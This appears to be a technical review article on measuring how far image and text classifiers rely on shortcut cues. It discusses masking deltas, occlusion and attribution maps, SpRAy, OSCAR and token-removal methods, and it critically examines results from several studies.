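# Detecting shortcut cues that cannot be named in advance: stand-in interventions and their failures

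## What a shortcut cue is, and how reliance on a known one is measured

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model gets the right answers on its training data by using a feature that the task is not about. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) use the usual example throughout their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A model has to sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Most of the waterbirds have water behind them, so the model can score well by classifying the background, but it then misclassifies a landbird photographed in front of a lake.

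Ordinary testing tends to miss reliance on a shortcut cue. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the waterbirds still have water behind them, and accuracy looks fine until someone tests the model on images from elsewhere. The consequences can be serious. Steinmann and colleagues list medical models for pneumonia and dementia that turned out to depend on hospital identifiers or image quality instead of signs of disease.

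The watery background is a *shortcut cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and that may stop predicting the label elsewhere. The bird is the *core feature*, the one the task is about. *Reliance* is how much a model's output depends on a feature, not how well the feature correlates with the label.

Text also contains shortcut cues. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, a large training set for this task, words such as "not", "no" and "never" in the hypothesis are associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, so the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high with such a word as without one. But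 a negation word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a contradiction. "The shop is shut" contradicts "The shop is open" without containing one, and "The shop is not open" follows from "The shop is shut".

An evaluator who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, such as an image's background or negation words in a text, can test this directly by removing the cue and checking whether accuracy falls. Often, evaluators have no particular cue in mind, so they use a *proxy intervention*, a change to the input or the model that stands in for removing an unidentified cue. For example, they cover the pixels that seem to matter most, swap every background, or ask a language model to propose candidate cues. These methods follow the same reasoning as the direct test and share its weaknesses.

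### Correlation, preference and reliance

Three questions about a cue are easily confused: whether it correlates with the label, whether the model relies on it, and whether it is spurious, meaning that the model ought not to rely on it. Counting examples in the dataset shows whether the cue correlates with the label. Reliance is a property of one trained model, so measuring it requires an experiment on that model.

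Ravuru and Srivastava ran such an experiment on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on MNLI. They had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a suspected pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the probability of the associated label changed. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 percentage points on average, and both models met the criteria for reliance. For three other patterns, only one of the two models met them. One of these patterns, opposite absolutes such as "all" in one sentence and "none" in the other, has an odds ratio of 8.05, far above that of plain negation. Removing it changed the label's probability by about 10 points in BERT and less than 3 in RoBERTa. Both models were trained on the same sentences, so the correlation alone cannot determine whether a model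 relies on a pattern.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the criteria on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That conclusion is right, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its average drop was still 7.4 points, similar to negation's, and it occurs in only 1 percent of the contradiction pairs. A shortage of examples could explain the failed test just as well as a lack of reliance. The split between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence for the conclusion.

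A model can also rely on a cue more than the cue's correlation with the label would justify. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with one core feature and one shortcut feature and set both properties by hand. The core feature agreed with the label in 90 percent of examples and the shortcut feature in fewer. When they amplified the shortcut feature enough, neural networks still relied on it more than on the core feature. Similarly, an image classifier shown pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better.

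When a shortcut feature and a core feature are correlated, a statistically ideal classifier will often use both, so some reliance on the shortcut is not a defect by the standards of the training data. Unlike cruder tests, the measure used by Hermann and colleagues accounts for this. They compute how closely a model's decisions follow the shortcut feature compared with the core feature, then subtract the same quantity for the ideal classifier to get the excess reliance. Outside artificial datasets, evaluators don't have the ideal classifier and must use the raw reliance.

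The cue a model prefers when two cues conflict may not be the one it normally relies on. In a well-known line of experiments, researchers show an image classifier a picture with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and record which object it names. Convolutional networks, for years the standard type of image model, mostly named the object that matched the texture, and many researchers concluded that such networks rely mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that this forced choice shows which cue prevails in a conflict, which need not be the cue the model depends on in an ordinary photograph. They suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. A standard network kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when they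 smoothed the texture away, but only 28 percent when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape.

### The masking delta

The basic way to measure a model's reliance on a feature is to suppress the feature and record how much accuracy is lost. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025) uses the plainest form of this measurement. In continual learning, a model learns one task after another and carries its weights over from the earlier tasks. Gu and Shi wanted to know whether this makes the model depend more heavily on an easy cue in the new task. They named their diagnostic the Einstellung Rigidity Index, after the psychologists' term for a habit of thought that blocks a better solution.

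Gu and Shi planted the cue themselves, so they knew what it was and where it appeared. They used CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes grouped into superclasses. In the first phase, they trained a ResNet-18 network on eight superclasses without the cue. In the second, they trained it on four new superclasses, and every image in two of these had a 4-by-4-pixel magenta square in the top-left corner. They ran both phases with each of five continual-learning methods. As a baseline, they trained another network from random weights on the second phase alone.

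They then scored each model twice on test images from the two marked superclasses, once with the magenta patch in place and once with a black square painted over it. For a model M, the *masking delta* is the difference:

Δ(M) = accuracy with the cue present − accuracy with the cue removed

A positive Δ means the model loses accuracy when the cue is removed. Gu and Shi subtract the baseline's Δ from the continual model's Δ to find out what the earlier training contributed, and call the result relative reliance.

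DER++ mixes stored examples from the first phase into the training of the second. It scored 0.601 with the patch and 0.676 with the mask, so its Δ is 0.601 − 0.676 = −0.075. The network trained from scratch scored 0.628 and 0.608 respectively, so its Δ is +0.020. The relative reliance of DER++ is the difference between the two Δs, −0.075 − 0.020 = −0.095. The other methods gave similar results.

| Model | With patch | Masked | Δ | Relative reliance |
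|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.628 ± 0.007 | 0.608 ± 0.033 | +0.020 | – |
| DER++ (replays stored examples) | 0.601 ± 0.015 | 0.676 ± 0.010 | −0.075 | −0.095 |
| EWC (penalizes changes to important weights) | 0.606 ± 0.045 | 0.691 ± 0.044 | −0.085 | −0.105 |
| GPM (restricts the direction of updates) | 0.602 ± 0.026 | 0.694 ± 0.024 | −0.092 | −0.112 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.600 ± 0.014 | 0.695 ± 0.015 | −0.095 | −0.115 |
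| DGR (replays generated images) | 0.381 ± 0.020 | 0.502 ± 0.050 | −0.121 | −0.141 |

A negative Δ means that the patch lowers the model's score. Gu and Shi write that it could also mean the model ignores the patch, but a model whose output did not depend on the patch would score about the same on both sets of images, so its Δ would be near zero. A Δ of −0.075 means that the patch changed the model's answers, mostly for the worse. The continual models therefore do respond to the magenta square, which Gu and Shi call a distractor.

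This shows a limit of Δ as a general measure of reliance. Δ measures the net effect on accuracy, but a model can depend on a cue without becoming more accurate. If a cue corrected fifty answers and spoiled fifty others, Δ would be zero. Gu and Shi partly address this by comparing absolute values, but only in cases where the cue does not help the baseline. DER++ falls outside those cases, but the same comparison gives 0.075 − 0.020 = +0.055. The continual model therefore looks more sensitive to the patch than the baseline when measured by absolute size, even though it looks less dependent on it when measured by relative reliance.

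The baseline's Δ of +0.020 may reflect mild reliance on the patch or just noise, since it is smaller than the spread of its masked accuracy (±0.033) and the experiment used only four random seeds. The drop for DER++ is much larger than the spread of either of its scores.

Some of the paper's text contradicts these numbers. One passage in the results and a figure caption state that masking improves accuracy for every model, including the baseline, but in the table the baseline loses accuracy under the mask. Another passage states that most of the continual models beat the baseline on patched images, but in the table the baseline beats all five. The abstract and the discussion agree with the table, so the table is the more reliable source.

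Relative reliance is one of three parts of the index. Adaptation delay is the number of extra passes through the second-phase data that the continual model needs, compared with the baseline, to reach a set accuracy (here 0.6). Performance deficit is the baseline's final accuracy on patched images minus the continual model's. Gu and Shi treat it as a warning when the continual model learns much faster than the baseline, reaches at least the same final accuracy, and has a positive relative reliance on a cue that helps the baseline. Fast learning alone is ambiguous because either useful knowledge from the first phase or an easy cue can produce it, and Δ is meant to tell the two apart. In the experiment, most continual models learned faster than the baseline (DGR never reached 0.6), but their final accuracy was slightly lower, by 0.027 for DER++, and their relative reliance was negative. Gu and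 Shi conclude that the index detected no shortcut-driven rigidity in this run.

The planted cue was rather weak, which may be part of the reason. The patch appeared on every image of both marked superclasses, so it could separate them from the two unmarked superclasses but not from each other. Gu and Shi suggest that the first phase nudged the networks towards features tied to image content. That would account for a Δ near zero, but it does not explain why accuracy rises by seven to twelve points when a black square replaces a magenta one.

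The reported results cover only patched and black-masked images, so each Δ in the table mixes the effect of removing magenta with the effect of adding black. A score on the original photographs, with no patch or mask, would have helped separate the two effects, and these photographs were available because the cue was planted.

### What a valid removal has to do

The difference between two accuracies measures reliance only if the evaluator removed the cue in a valid way. A valid removal eliminates the cue, leaves the rest of the input intact (especially the core feature), and produces an input the model can process normally. If the edited input is too unlike the data the model was trained on, accuracy may fall for that reason alone, and the fall will look the same as one caused by reliance on the cue.

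Gu and Shi's black square does almost no damage to the rest of the picture, because the magenta patch had already overwritten the sixteen pixels it covers. But it may not remove the cue. If a model's output depends on a sharp-edged square in the corner, and only loosely on the square's colour, the cue is still present after masking. The masked picture is also not a normal input, because every training image from those two superclasses had magenta in that corner.

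With natural features, it is hard to remove one cue without damaging another, and Burgert and colleagues are unusual in having measured this trade-off. Before testing any model, they checked their edits on 800 photographs, using scores on which the unedited image counts as 1. A box blur, the crudest kind of smoothing, reduced texture to 0.19 but also reduced shape to 0.36. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while trying to keep edges, preserved shape at 0.80 but left texture at 0.52. Because the bilateral filter removes only about half the texture, a small accuracy loss under it shows that the model copes with half the texture, but doesn't show that it could do without texture altogether. Shuffling the pieces of a picture did better on these scores, reducing shape to 0.18 and leaving texture intact.

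The standard network kept 28 percent of its accuracy under shuffling, while a network with the same architecture and a more modern training recipe kept 62 percent. Burgert and colleagues attribute the gain to training that encourages a broader use of features. However, modern recipes also expose a network to heavily altered images, so some of the gap could come from the second network being more used to chopped-up pictures. Accuracy under shuffling cannot distinguish between these explanations.

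Some cues have no location that a mask could cover. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied one such cue, the sequence of parts of speech in a question, which can correlate with a subject area in the training data. In one example, a language model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?". For a controlled experiment, however, they fine-tuned three sizes of the OLMo-2 language model on artificial data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, and nonsense in the familiar pattern drew the expected answer in only 13 to 24 percent of cases. When they replaced key words with their opposites, which breaks the meaning but keeps the sentence fluent, the models still gave the expected answer at least 90 percent of the time.

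Removing a cue like this requires rewriting the sentence, which changes more than the grammatical pattern. When Shaib and colleagues paraphrased the questions while keeping their meaning, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.53. The drop may be due to the missing pattern, unfamiliar vocabulary, or both. The largest model's accuracy fell only from 0.94 to 0.84, so the same kind of edit can disturb one model much more than another.

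All of this requires someone to name the cue. When nobody can, Gu and Shi suggest several substitutes: sliding a small occluder over the image to find influential pixels, then masking them; deleting regions that an attribution map marks as important; and replacing backgrounds or colours with neutral content. They add a few control masks to catch false alarms. They tested none of these and warn that the substitutes can bias Δ.

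### Why training data cannot settle which feature is spurious

If the backgrounds are removed flawlessly and the bird classifier loses twenty points of accuracy, the model relies on the background. Whether that is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone might want to classify the photographs by habitat. The background would then be the core feature and the bird's plumage the spurious one, even though the photographs, labels and model would be the same.

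*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a feature is spurious if it carries information about the label beyond what the core feature carries during training, but not during deployment. This is clear enough, but the second condition concerns data that do not yet exist at the time of evaluation. The definition is also somewhat narrow. If the core feature fully determines the label, no cue can add information, so none counts as spurious. Yet Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple linear model that puts weight on shortcut cues in that situation.

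The strength of a feature's correlation with the label does not show whether the feature is spurious. In recordings of actors expressing emotions, *FiLoRA* (2026) found that surface features of the video shared about as much information with the label as the facial expressions did. More generally, no amount of training data is enough to identify the spurious feature if the data consist only of inputs and labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any such dataset with a spurious feature, another account of how the data were generated fits equally well but has different stable features.

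One worked example uses handwritten digits, 0 or 1, in red or green ink, each with one of two labels. In the pooled data, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75 percent of examples, only shape matches in 11.25 percent, only colour matches in 21.25 percent, and neither matches in 3.75 percent. So shape matches the label in 75 percent of examples and colour in 85 percent.

One possible explanation of these numbers is that the label comes from the shape, with a fixed error rate of 25 percent, and the colour comes from the label, with an error rate that depends on the environment (the conditions under which the data were collected). Colour matches the label in 80 percent of examples in one environment and 90 percent in another, so it matches in 85 percent of an equal mix of the two. Shape and colour then both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the examples, as observed.

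On the other account, the label comes from the colour, with a constant error rate of 15 percent, and the shape follows the label in 80 percent of examples in one environment and 70 percent in the other. In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75 percent of the time, and the product is again 0.6375. The remaining three proportions also agree, so the pooled data can't distinguish the two accounts, however many digits are collected. But if the relationship between colour and shape changes next year, a model that relies on colour will fail if shape is the stable cue and hold up if colour is.

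Lin and colleagues built both versions. The task in the familiar one, Colored MNIST, is to name the digit, and in the other, which they call MCOLOR, it is in effect to name the colour. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10 percent of the time. Ordinary training reached almost the same accuracy on the two training sets, 86.4 and 86.3 percent, but on the test sets it scored 14.5 percent on Colored MNIST, where shape is the stable feature, and 80.1 percent on MCOLOR, where colour is. EIIL, a method that tries to infer the environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model, scored 67.2 and 17.8 percent. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to the examples that a simple model gets wrong, scored 21.2 and 74.2 percent. Each method did badly on one of the two tasks because it has a built-in assumption about what spurious features look like, and that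 assumption suits only one task.

Any rule of thumb of this kind has the same problem. Some methods assume that simple features such as colour are spurious. Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Let Samples Speak* that this assumption fails when the Colored MNIST task changes from naming digits to naming colours.

The result also applies to masking tests. The two training sets have the same statistics, so ordinary training should produce much the same model from each, and turning the digits grey should reduce both models' accuracy by about the same amount. The Δ for colour would be large in both cases, even though colour is a shortcut on Colored MNIST and the intended cue on MCOLOR.

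Information from outside the inputs and labels does help. Lin and colleagues recorded which environment each digit came from and applied invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label holds across environments. It scored 66.4 percent on Colored MNIST and 84.7 percent on MCOLOR, fairly close to the 72.1 and 85.0 percent of models they trained on the stable feature alone. However, according to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), recovering the stable features is statistically impossible when the environments are too alike and feasible only when they are diverse enough. If colour had matched the label in 85 percent of examples in every environment, the environment labels would not have helped.

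Someone still has to decide which environments matter, and researchers' criteria vary widely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. The reasons, of which a paper could give several, were that the correlation would not generalize to new data (44 percent of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36 percent), was harmful (28 percent), or would not be used by a human (18 percent). Only 4 percent used the standard causal definition from statistics. Bell and Wang argue that this definition would not be enough, because a correlation can be useful and stable even when neither variable causes the other. For example, the brightness of the night is a guide to the range of the tide because both depend on the moon.

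Intervening on a model therefore measures how much it relies on a cue, but judging the cue spurious requires knowledge of the task and of where people will use the model. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detector that responded to a metal token in the corner of the X-ray. Covering the token and rescoring the images would measure how much the detector depends on it. Calling this dependence a fault requires knowing that radiology technicians place the token, and do so slightly differently at each hospital.

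## Using occlusion and attribution maps to find the cue

An evaluator without a particular cue in mind can start from the parts of the input that affect the output most. Two of the substitutes Gu and Shi suggest begin with an *attribution map*, which gives each part of an image a score meant to show how much it influenced the output. The evaluator then masks the highest-scoring parts and computes Δ as they would for a known cue.

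### Sliding a square over the image

Occlusion sensitivity goes back to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using the surrounding context, they covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square and monitored the output. The probability of the correct class dropped significantly when the square covered the object.

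The procedure starts with a run on the untouched image, which gives the probability p of the class in question. The evaluator places the square in one corner, runs the model again to get p₁, shifts the square a few pixels, gets p₂, and so on across the whole image. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) writes out the map as an algorithm. The score of a pixel u is

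H(u) = Σ (1 − pᵢ/p), summed over the positions i at which the square covers u,

and a final division makes the scores of all pixels add up to 1. If p is 0.90 and covering a patch of water lowers it to 0.45, each pixel under the square gains 0.5. If covering a branch raises it to 0.99, those pixels lose 0.1.

Occlusion maps are slow to compute. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has (224 − 16)/8 + 1 = 27 positions in each direction, so one map takes 27 × 27 = 729 passes through the model, plus one for the unoccluded image. A thousand images take 730,000 passes. A map computed from gradients typically needs one forward and one backward pass per image.

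Because the squares overlap, a pixel in the middle of the image lies under four of them at this spacing, but a pixel in the extreme corner lies under only one. The plain sum therefore gives a cue in the corner, where tags and logos often sit, about a quarter of the score it would get for the same effect in the middle. Dividing each pixel's sum by the number of squares that covered it corrects this.

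The evaluator then uses the map to mask the most influential 2 to 5 percent of pixels, the share Gu and Shi suggest, and compares accuracy before and after. On a 224-pixel image, that is roughly 1,000 to 2,500 pixels, the area of four to ten 16-pixel squares. In Gu and Shi's 32-pixel images, the magenta patch takes up 1.6 percent of the area. Even with a perfect map, the mask would therefore cover the patch plus four or five other pixels at 2 percent, and about 35 others at 5 percent.

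### Deleting what the average map highlights

Attribution-guided deletion uses one mask for a whole class. The evaluator uses gradients or occlusion to compute an attribution map for every validation image of the class, then averages the maps pixel by pixel. The mask is the highest-scoring region of the average map, up to a fixed area. The evaluator deletes that region from every test image of the class and computes Δ.

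This works only if the cue stays in one place. Suppose a small logo appears in every image of a class, but in a random cell of a seven-by-seven grid. The average map then spreads the logo's score evenly over the 49 cells, and deleting any one cell removes the logo from only about 2 percent of the test images. Δ would be close to zero even if the model relied only on the logo. Gu and Shi avoided this by adding their patch after the training images were randomly cropped and flipped, so it never moved. They list this fixed position as a limitation.

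Averaging maps across images can also highlight a misleading region. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ship classifier. The wheelhouse matters most in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others, but the averaged maps highlight the centre of the image most. Deleting the centre would remove much of the ship from most pictures.

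The occlusion procedure better handles a cue that changes position between images because it builds a separate mask for each image, but it requires 729 passes per test image.

### Why a large Δ does not show a shortcut

Both procedures select pixels because the output depends on them, and in a good classifier those pixels may well belong to the core feature. Suppose one bird classifier uses only the bird and another uses only the water. Masking the most influential 5 percent of pixels might cover the head and beak for the first and part of the lake for the second. Both could lose thirty points of accuracy, which would give them the same Δ.

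We should expect a positive Δ from almost any accurate model, since the mask was built to do damage. Comparing it with masks of equal area in random positions, one of Gu and Shi's controls, would confirm that the selected pixels matter more than others, but this would be true whether those pixels showed the beak or the lake. Zeiler and Fergus took a sharp drop when the object was covered as a good sign.

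An evaluator has to look at the masked region and decide whether it is part of the task. This is easier than naming a cue in advance, because the evaluator only has to recognize it. But it works only if the map shows the cue when the model relies on it, and not when it doesn't, and if the evaluator notices the cue.

### Planted cues and the people looking for them

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both assumptions in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images from the pre-puberty class.

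To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they took images without it that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class j:

spurious score = P(model answers j with the cue added, given that it answered another class without it)

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The experiment compares models that depend heavily on a cue with models that nearly ignore it. It did not test weaker reliance, which is presumably harder to spot.

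The tests covered four kinds of attribution map. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change with each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages this over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients accumulate the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network. None of these is an occlusion map, so the results apply to occlusion with a sliding square only by analogy.

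Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score for how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They defined three measures of reliability:

- Known-cue detection compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. High values are good.
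- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal models' maps of images without the cue. A high value means the maps give no sign that anything is wrong.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps of images with the cue. A high value means that a sound model's map looks like a defective one's. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the cue.

These are the values for the hand X-rays:

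| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-cue detection | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
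| False alarm, against the ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

These maps are reasonably helpful to an evaluator who already suspects the tag. Known-cue detection for the tag ranges from 0.47 to 0.81 on the two X-ray tasks and from 0.71 to 0.88 on the dogs. Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes. Known-cue detection for the blur does not exceed 0.35 on any task.

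The false alarms are a more serious problem. On the dog photographs, the spurious model's gradient map matches the ideal map of the tag with an SSIM score of 0.71, while the map from the normal model, which ignores the tag, scores 0.76. An evaluator who saw the tag highlighted in such a map could not tell whether the model uses it. The hand X-rays separate the two models better, with the largest gap, 0.67 against 0.46, coming from integrated gradients. Some of the overlap between the models' scores may come from SSIM itself, because it treats two blank regions as alike and an ideal map of a small tag is mostly blank.

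By Adebayo and colleagues' own definition, a high cause-for-concern value is the bad result. For the tag, only guided backpropagation scores high, at 0.64 to 0.75, producing maps that look much the same for both models. The other three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42 across the tasks, which counts as weak similarity. Their maps for the spurious model differed noticeably from those for the normal model even when no tag was in the picture. These lower values fit poorly with the conclusion Adebayo and colleagues draw from them, that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue.

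Their conclusion can still be right, because in practice an evaluator has only one model. A difference between its map and a sound model's map is useful only if the evaluator has the sound model's map or can see that something is wrong without it. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the defect, because two normal models trained from different random seeds might produce maps that differ just as much. None of the measures includes that comparison.

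The study of human participants is more direct evidence. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people and asked them to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other, "blinded" group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The concept scores came from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user supplies as example images. These are the median ratings:

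| Shown to participants | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded participants did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the methods. Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV conclusively rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV requires someone to name the concept first, so it is of little use for finding a cue nobody suspects.

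The maps did apparently make blinded participants less comfortable with the spurious model, but did not convince them to reject it. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. About half of the participants had limited or no familiarity with machine learning and only 30 were researchers in the field, so a specialist audit team might do better than these medians suggest.

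### When maps did expose an unsuspected cue

An attribution map can only highlight what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier of sheep and cows that had learned to rely on a planted patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based map, could not show why, because the patch was missing from those images. The cue became visible only when the researchers traced the errors to the training images behind them.

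However, an ordinary test set usually contains many images with the cue, so an evaluator who looks at enough maps should find it. This is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found two cues that no one had been looking for.

One study examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of local image features. The study made its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. When it reaches the pixels, their shares add up to the original score.

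For some horse pictures, the older model's maps concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of horse pictures in the dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the tag's effect by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older model's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence that the older model relied on the tag than the maps alone.

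Because inspecting maps one by one is laborious, they also automated part of the search with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes maps for all images of a class, shrinks them to a common size, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which derives groups from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups, which a person then examines. For the horses, SpRAy found four groups of maps: those centred on the horse and rider, those centred on hurdles and other riding equipment, and separate groups for the tag in portrait and in landscape pictures. Averaging the maps over the class would have mixed the two tag positions with everything else.

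SpRAy also found a cue in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. In one group of aeroplane maps, the attribution was concentrated on the padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Manual inspection of the maps for all 20 classes had not revealed this cue.

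These discoveries are hard to dismiss and hard to reconcile with the pessimism of Adebayo and colleagues. But the source tag and the padding were favourable cases, since both were visible, well away from the object, and in a few regular positions. The tag was also missing from most horse pictures, so the maps for pictures that had it stood out from the rest. If every horse picture had carried the tag in the same corner, the maps might have formed only one group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy on small datasets where almost all images of a class share the cue, and report that it struggles with such severe imbalance and with complex features.

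Discovering an unsuspected cue with maps proves that they can expose one, but nobody knows how many other cues the same maps missed. Researchers can count the misses when they plant the cues themselves.

### OSCAR and the missing normal model

OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), tries to supply the normal model that a single evaluator lacks for comparison. It compares the maps of three models: the model under test, a baseline model trained on the same task with data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and an attribute model trained to predict that attribute. If the tested model uses sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis, its maps should resemble the attribute model's more than the baseline can explain.

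For each test image, OSCAR divides each model's map into regions and ranks the regions by average score. The median rank of each region over all images gives one ranking per model. OSCAR then fits the tested model's ranking and the attribute model's ranking to the baseline's by linear regression, and correlates what is left over:

ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute), where each e is the part of a ranking that the baseline's ranking does not predict

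Achara and colleagues tried this on hair colour in photographs of faces and on fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with sex or gender as the attribute. In each case they trained the tested model on 10,000 images, of which only 50 went against the planted association. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the network and how they divided the image. It was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The correlation fell as they added more exceptions to the training data, to below zero for the faces and towards zero for the X-rays.

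A correlation between maps is not an intervention, but they also intervened during testing by turning down the network's features in the regions linked to gender and turning up those in the regions linked to the task. For one network on the faces, this raised *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over the groups defined by label and attribute, from 20.8 to 74.8 percent. Maps with the same scores shifted to other places gave 21.1 percent on average, so the location mattered. A second network improved less, from 17.2 to 38.0 percent, and shifted maps gave 27.1 percent.

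OSCAR works only for attributes that someone has already named. The evaluator needs labels for the attribute, enough balanced data to train the baseline, and images aligned well enough that a region shows the same thing in each. Anyone with those labels can already compare accuracy between the groups, but OSCAR also shows which image regions are involved. This could be valuable when the evaluator knows that sex predicts the diagnosis but cannot see sex in a brain scan.

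Taking the median over all images also brings back the difficulty with moving cues. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore keep a separate map for each image and group the maps, much as SpRAy does. Across five datasets, they found that a single dataset could contain several distinct patterns with different error rates, which one overall map would have hidden. The method still requires the attribute to be known. They also report that masking the regions linked to the task substantially degrades classification, so an evaluator who masks influential pixels without knowing what they contain can expect false alarms.

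### Removing tokens and comparing with the object's outline

An outline of the object can also help separate core features from possible shortcuts. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each as a token. The model used in the paper turns a 224-pixel image into 196 tokens. The method drops one token at a time and records how much the probability of the correct class falls, which takes 196 passes instead of 729. Dropping a token leaves no painted square, so it should also reduce missingness bias, the distortion caused by a model reacting to the mask itself.

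They then compare the influence of tokens inside and outside the box that human annotators drew around the object:

A-TSI = mean influence outside the box / mean influence inside the box

M-TSI = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

They interpret a value above 1 as a sign of spurious correlation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method flagged pictures whose most influential tokens lay on a watermark. Scores also differed between models with the same architecture. On images that all three of their models classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for a model trained on labelled images and 0.35 for DINO, which learned from unlabelled images.

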